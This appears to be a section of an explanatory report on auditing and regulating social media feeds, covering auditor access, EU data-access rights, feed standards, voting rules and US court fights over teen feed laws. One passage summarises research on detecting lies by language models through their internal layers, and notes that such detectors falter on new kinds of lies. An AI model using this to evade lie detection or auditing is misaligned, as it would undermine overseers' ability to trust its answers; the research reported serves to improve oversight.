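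Nobody knows how often platforms deceive auditors. The paper's two real examples are research collaborations in which Meta's data or algorithm turned out to be inconsistent. One appears to be the 2020 election study. Facebook had publicly announced its change to the ordinary feed, so the case shows that a system can differ from its usual form during a study, but it isn't evidence of intent to deceive.

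### How much access is enough

Auditors usually ask for more access to a system, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho compare the value of this access with that of two other resources, the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power she can use for analysis. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources on three tasks.

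| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and more computing power |
| Detect when a developer reports the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal workings |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 large language models | Access to one internal layer |

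For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, her score for detecting substituted answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries she made. Seeing the number behind each answer raised her score by 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers added about 0.11 more.

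More data could partly make up for less access in the third task. With 3,000 replies and no view of the model's internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90 at detecting lies. She scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and that same access. But an auditor who scored 0.99 on the kind of lie she had trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

None of these models was a recommender system, so the numbers don't carry over to feeds, though the reasoning probably does. The number of body-image videos in a feed is a fact about its output, so a regulator could measure it well with enough representative accounts, even without seeing the ranking model. She would need to see more of the system to find out whether the company is answering honestly. Even that might not be enough, because the developer in the experiment on substituted answers handed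 over genuine internal data for the wrong query, and a more determined developer might forge the data.

### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. The EU had designated some 25 of these services by September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Since 2023, Article 40(12) has let researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national regulator under Article 40(4) for data that isn't public, which could include the records needed to check whether a feed meets a standard.

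X's handling of the first route contributed to its fine in December 2025. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that €40 million of the €120 million fine concerned researchers' access. They draw on a partly redacted copy of the decision, which Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. Three employees later worked on them part-time, and X's acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. X also prohibited researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts from its pages.

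The European Commission found that X was wrong to charge researchers where it offered no free alternative, and wrong to reject people because they were not affiliated with an institution or lived outside the EU. The data X did provide was the same data anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

Researchers have also gone to court for access to data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes how a Berlin court ordered X on 17 February to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International access to public data, without quotas, until 30 June. The group wanted to study risks to the Hungarian elections. It had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The new ruling confirms that researchers can sue in their own country.

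On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X promised to let eligible researchers scrape data, process applications faster and provide generous free access. Samuel doubts that this will last and notes that none of the applicants in one public tracker had obtained direct access from X. New applications will show whether X keeps its promises.

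Access to non-public data has been slower. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes the process. The regulator in the platform's home country assesses the researchers and their project, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for amendments, and the dispute may go to mediation. Most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland, but by mid-2026 the Irish regulator had issued no requests and had reportedly rejected one application.

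Researchers with access to platform data may still not see all of it. Stravato Emes cites findings that the platforms' research tools omit about half of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. If each video had a 25% chance of being missing, a researcher would have every video from a run of 10 only 6% of the time. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines "data", so companies can offer ready-made, anonymised totals. Such totals can't show whether one person's feed contained a run of similar videos.

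### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have reasons to resist disclosure besides avoiding criticism. A list of the videos a teenager watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. Published moderation rules would help spammers evade them. Competitors could learn from a ranking model that took years to build. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can let people extract training data or work out how a model operates.

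These objections are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Privacy is a good reason not to publish viewing histories, but it doesn't stop a company from counting how many accounts exceeded a limit. Security is a good reason to keep spam filters from the public, though an auditor bound by confidentiality could still inspect them. Trade secrecy did little to justify X's restrictions on public posts that it was already selling. When X cited data protection as a reason to reject researchers outside the EU, the Commission replied that X itself had to ensure that any transfer complied with privacy law.

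Bekavac and Mayer accept that X's code will have some gaps for reasons of secrecy and security. But outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified. An independent regulator could inspect the material and decide, so a company couldn't settle the matter just by calling something a secret.

### Checking a company's count against its users' records

For the draft body-image standard, a regulator could combine TikTok's records with users' recordings of their own feeds. TikTok would file a sealed record of what it had recommended to each teenage account. It would learn only afterwards which users had agreed, with their parents, to make recordings. An auditor would compare those users' recordings with TikTok's record, then calculate the official figure from TikTok's full records.

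The regulator needs both TikTok's records and the volunteers' recordings. Suppose 1% of accounts received a long run and TikTok removed them all from its records. With 300 randomly chosen volunteers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one had a recording that exposed the deletion. But 300 volunteers are too few to show whether TikTok met the 1% limit. If 3 of them had a long run, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. TikTok's records cover enough accounts to measure the share precisely, and the recordings give the regulator a reason to trust those records.

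The scheme depends on recording what people see on their phones, which browser extensions can't do. TikTok must also not be able to identify the volunteers in advance, or it could give them a gentler feed. And the volunteers need to resemble other teenagers, so the regulator would have to invite teenagers at random and publish how many refused.

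## Who should set the standard, and by what procedure?

An audit can establish that 0.9% of teenagers received a long run of body-image videos last month, but not whether 1% is an acceptable limit. Similarly, in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding reliable news to people's feeds slightly reduced polarization but made their experience slightly worse. Even if both effects had been measured exactly, someone would have had to decide whether the trade-off was worth making.

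Any standard will disappoint some people, so whoever sets it needs authority that those people will accept. *Recommendation Systems in Social Media*, a review by the American children's charity Common Sense Media, finds no widely agreed process for choosing which signals platforms should prioritise or for weighing the trade-offs. Stray and colleagues doubt that one definition of value could fit every recommender system, partly because people's politics differ and partly because value depends on context.

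### Companies

Companies mostly set their own standards. They know their systems, can test a change within weeks, and may lose users if they choose badly. Letting them set the standards also keeps governments out of decisions about what people read. The main weakness is that users usually can't overrule the companies.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its governing policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, most of them against the company's proposals. Facebook had over a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if more than 300 million had voted. The company adopted the proposals, including one that ended user voting.

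Governments can also bargain with a company. Besides the two-hour default limit for teenagers, Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states lets teenagers choose a non-algorithmic feed and lets parents make it the default, according to International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Part of the payment depended on YouTube and TikTok also adopting specified measures, but neither joined. The settlement therefore leaves Meta's main rivals free to compete for the time teenagers no longer spend on Instagram.

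### Legislatures and regulators

A law binds every competitor at once, and voters can remove the people who passed it. New York's legislature adopted the SAFE for Kids Act in 2024 and left the details to the state's attorney general, who published final rules in July 2026. Under these rules, the Act covers a service if at least 20% of its user interactions come from personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). This threshold determines which companies must comply, but it doesn't set a standard for how good a feed has to be.

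The main weakness of letting governments set the standard is that politicians have a stake in what feeds show. A government that can define a good feed could define it in a way that hides its critics, which is one reason constitutions limit the state's power over speech.

### Technical standards bodies

Standards bodies, where engineers and other specialists write shared specifications, could define "a run of similar videos" so that it means the same thing at TikTok as at Instagram. Article 44 of the Digital Services Act requires the European Commission to promote voluntary standards on subjects such as auditing, data access, the protection of minors, and how platforms present the choice between recommender systems. The article doesn't include standards for what rankings should optimize.

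The well-being standard IEEE 7010 came closer to answering that question in 2020. Stray and colleagues explain that well-being assessments combine reported feelings ("I am tired"), reported facts ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. But IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice that companies don't have to follow, and it sets no minimum level of well-being that a product must achieve.

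Technical standards bodies are better suited to deciding how to count body-image videos than to deciding how many a recommender may show. Their expertise in measurement gives them no special authority over values, and large companies can afford to send more people to their committee meetings than charities can.

### Expert panels

Experts can study a problem for longer than most legislators can, and may not depend on winning elections or making sales. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, has taken appeals about individual posts since 2020. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily announcing sweeping changes to its moderation that January. The Board's decision on a post binds Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. *Better Feeds*, written by researchers and former industry staff, isn't binding on anyone.

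A panel's expertise covers only part of the decision. A psychiatrist can estimate how repeated dieting videos affect a vulnerable teenager, but is no more entitled than anyone else to decide how many teenagers a platform may expose to such videos.

### Randomly chosen citizens

Aviv Ovadya, who later co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, proposed in 2021 that platforms refer contested policies to assemblies of their users. Organisers would choose members by lottery so that they resembled the whole population, pay them for their time, and let them question experts before they made recommendations. Such assemblies avoid the low turnout that defeated Facebook's votes, because a few hundred members can represent a billion users. They also suit companies whose users live in many countries and have no common parliament.

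Meta has tried a version called Community Forums. It first ran a pilot on misleading climate posts with about 250 people in five countries. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Participants generally supported using video recordings to act against it. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Most thought chatbots could use people's past conversations or behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it.

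None of these recommendations bound Meta. The company also chose the subjects, and it has not asked a forum what its feeds should maximise. Whoever runs an assembly can influence the result by choosing the question and the experts, so an assembly run by the company it is meant to guide will struggle to persuade critics.

An assembly can gain more authority if an elected body commits to responding. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Parliament then held a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change. A regulator could ask a citizens' panel to choose the threshold in the draft standard for body-image videos, and promise either to adopt the panel's figure or publish its reasons for refusing. Specialists would still handle sampling and error margins.

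### Combining judgements that conflict

Even a well-chosen panel will disagree, so it needs a rule for turning many opinions into one decision. One method gives each group of stakeholders a weight:

total = w₁ × effect on users + w₂ × effect on creators + w₃ × effect on everyone else

Suppose a change to a ranking is worth +2 to users and −3 to creators, and affects nobody else. If users have a weight of 0.7 and creators 0.3, the total is +0.5 and the change goes ahead. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −0.5 and it doesn't. This method also needs a common scale for gains and losses, and whoever applies it has to account for people outside the system. Stray and colleagues mention navigation apps that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, where residents may not use the apps.

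Voting avoids the need for a common scale, because people only have to put the options in order. But different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Imagine that a panel of 100 people ranks three possible default feeds:

| Panel members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | Engagement-based | Survey-based | Chronological |
| 45 people | Survey-based | Chronological | Engagement-based |

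Under majority rule, the engagement-based feed wins with 55 first choices. Under a Borda count, which gives 2 points for each first choice and 1 for each second choice, the survey-based feed wins. It gets 145 points (90 from first choices and 55 from second choices), while the engagement-based feed gets 110 and the chronological feed gets 45.

Both rules look fair, since majority rule gives most people their favourite and the Borda count favours an option that nobody puts last. But the Borda winner can depend on which other options are on the list. Without the chronological feed, which was nobody's first choice, the engagement-based feed wins by 55 to 45 under both rules. An organiser who wanted the survey-based feed could get it by adding a third option that had no chance of winning. A panel should therefore settle the list and the voting rule before anyone knows how people will vote.

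The service that matched donated food with recipients used a Borda count to combine its participants' modelled preferences.

*Jury Learning*, a 2022 paper by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, presents a model that predicts how each person who labelled its training examples would judge a comment. Software usually learns only the majority opinion of its labellers, which hides disagreement. With this model, a moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many women or Black people it should include, and the system selects labellers who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them. In the study, the juries that moderators specified changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic.

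A platform could use such a jury to judge millions of posts, more than any human panel could read. But the simulated jurors haven't heard evidence or argued with one another, and the real people they represent haven't agreed to the verdict. So it makes more sense to use them to apply a standard that a real panel has chosen than to choose the standard.

### Is ranking speech?

The US First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech, but it leaves private companies free to adopt almost any ranking standard. American courts have long protected a newspaper's right to choose what it prints. The dispute over feeds is about whether ranking posts is a similar choice.

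In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority opinion treated a feed compiled under a platform's own content guidelines as protected expression. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states wanted to balance online debate, and that courts have consistently rejected this justification. A US law requiring bridging-based ranking, or equal space for opposing opinions, would probably fail for the same reason.

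In a footnote in *Moody*, the Court said it was not addressing feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same issue in a separate opinion. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* shows, she thought the First Amendment protects a company whose staff decide what to remove and use an algorithm to carry out that decision. She was less sure it protects the use of an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

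California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving a user they know to be a minor a feed based on information about that user or their device, unless a parent consents. It also limits time on such a feed to an hour a day unless the parent changes the setting. Feeds that users explicitly request, such as posts from a creator they have chosen, are exempt. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law, but in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the feed rules stand. Nelson (2025) wrote for the court in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* that the group had not shown that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, with evidence about their own systems.

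On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to suspend the feed rules. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, accepted that removing hate speech expresses a moral judgement, but found that personalisation does not. Davila reasoned that showing someone cat videos expresses no view about cats, and that the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. The companies had argued that their staff chose to maximise engagement, but Davila did not think this choice conveyed a message either. The ruling is preliminary, and Davila wrote that further evidence could change the outcome. The companies have appealed, and the Ninth Circuit will probably hear the case in spring 2027.

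Critics say Davila drew the line in the wrong place. Calvert (2026) argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what will interest them. Calvert also asks why a judgement that a post is bad should get more protection than a judgement that a reader will enjoy it, and points out that real feeds blend the two. TikTok makes a similar argument about a later California law, comparing its feed's selections to those that bookshops and television networks make for their customers.

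The comparison to a mirror is incomplete. In the example of the puppy and the quarrel, the order flipped only because the company made a comment worth more points. But that weight applied to every post, whatever its subject, so it is hard to say what message the company was sending about puppies or quarrels. Davila's reasoning also has the odd consequence that courts would treat promoting posts because they are compassionate as a protected value judgement, but might not protect a company that promotes whatever holds people's attention.

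Users have rights too. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which three civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that SB 976 interferes with teenagers' freedom of speech. The companies had already argued that the law violates users' right to receive information. Davila rejected this, partly because minors can still search for specific content on the platform. Search helps a teenager who already knows what to look for, but much of the value of recommendations is in showing people things they wouldn't have searched for.

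### Ranking as product design

A court can accept that a feed involves speech and still let a state enforce a law about its design. On 14 October 2026, the federal appeals court in Atlanta allowed Florida to enforce HB 3, which bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The court found that the law affects speech but probably treats all content alike, according to the opinion quoted in Biometric Update's *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media*. The state therefore had to meet only an intermediate test, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* quotes the judge's remark that Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, was as likely to be affected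 as Instagram.

This defence is stronger than the mirror argument because it doesn't depend on a judge agreeing that ranking expresses no message. It works best for design standards. Outcome standards face a different obstacle, which is vagueness. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court considered another California law, on the use of children's data, and found the phrases "material detriment" and "best interests of children" too vague to enforce, because companies couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count. Johnson had filed a brief supporting California, but describes this part of the ruling as a defeat for the state.

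The draft standard for body-image videos would avoid that problem by giving exact numbers. But it singles out videos by subject, and American courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. A company could adopt the draft voluntarily, and the EU could consider it under its own law, but an American state would struggle to impose it.

Two newer laws will test the argument from design:

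- **California's AB 1709** bars platforms from giving personalised feeds or autoplay to under-16s, even if their parents consent. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November, and Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*, reports that on 3 December the state refused to delay enforcement voluntarily.
- **New York's SAFE for Kids Act** takes effect on 25 January 2027. It requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds for under-18s, and separate permission for notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. NetChoice sued on 23 November, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

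The two laws also differ in who decides, with New York leaving the choice to parents and AB 1709 taking it away from them. TikTok's complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), describes a mother who has set a 30-minute limit and is happy for her 15-year-old to discover musicians and science teachers through the feed. AB 1709 would overrule her, but its defenders can answer that many parents lack the time to supervise an app, and that a teenager whose friends are all on the feed will press hard for permission.

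The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. This is in tension with their claim that a feed is their own expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an expected trade-off, in which a platform that adds its own expression loses some of its Section 230 protection but gains First Amendment protection. The law firm thinks Davila's order casts doubt on this trade-off, so a company might have neither protection.

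### When countries disagree

American speech law doesn't apply elsewhere, and other countries have reached different conclusions about teenagers' use of social media. Australia banned under-16s from it in December 2025. Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* that France passed a similar law, but its top court struck it down over concerns about free expression. The table shows what a 15-year-old could have under five sets of rules.

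| Place | Rule for a 15-year-old |
|---|---|
| Australia | No account |
| California, from January 2027 unless a court intervenes | An account, but no personalised feed |
| New York, from late January 2027 unless a court intervenes | A personalised feed only with a parent's consent |
| Florida | An account on a platform with addictive features only with a parent's consent |
| European Union, under the proposed KIDS Act | An account, with restrictions on feeds based on profiling |

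Although these five rules differ, a company could comply with all of them by refusing accounts to everyone under 16, because none requires it to give a 15-year-old a personalised feed. That would be simple, but a decision by Australia's parliament would then override the choices of parents in New York.

The alternative is to apply each country's rules to the people who live there. This is technically straightforward for a large platform, which already builds a separate list for each user and could use different weights in each country. It costs more for a small company, and it requires knowing users' locations and ages. Critics of age checks object that adults would also have to hand over personal data.

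Separate feeds can even satisfy rules that conflict with each other. Suppose one country required equal space for both sides of a debate and another required space in proportion to public opinion, which was split 80 to 20. A company could comply with both only by running a separate version of the feed in each country. Companies may also have a legal reason to keep the versions apart. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws, including the Digital Services Act, might violate US law.

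Even with national versions, however, one country's ranking can affect what people see in another. A creator with followers in both countries usually makes one video for all of them, and has good reason to suit it to the ranking that brings more views.
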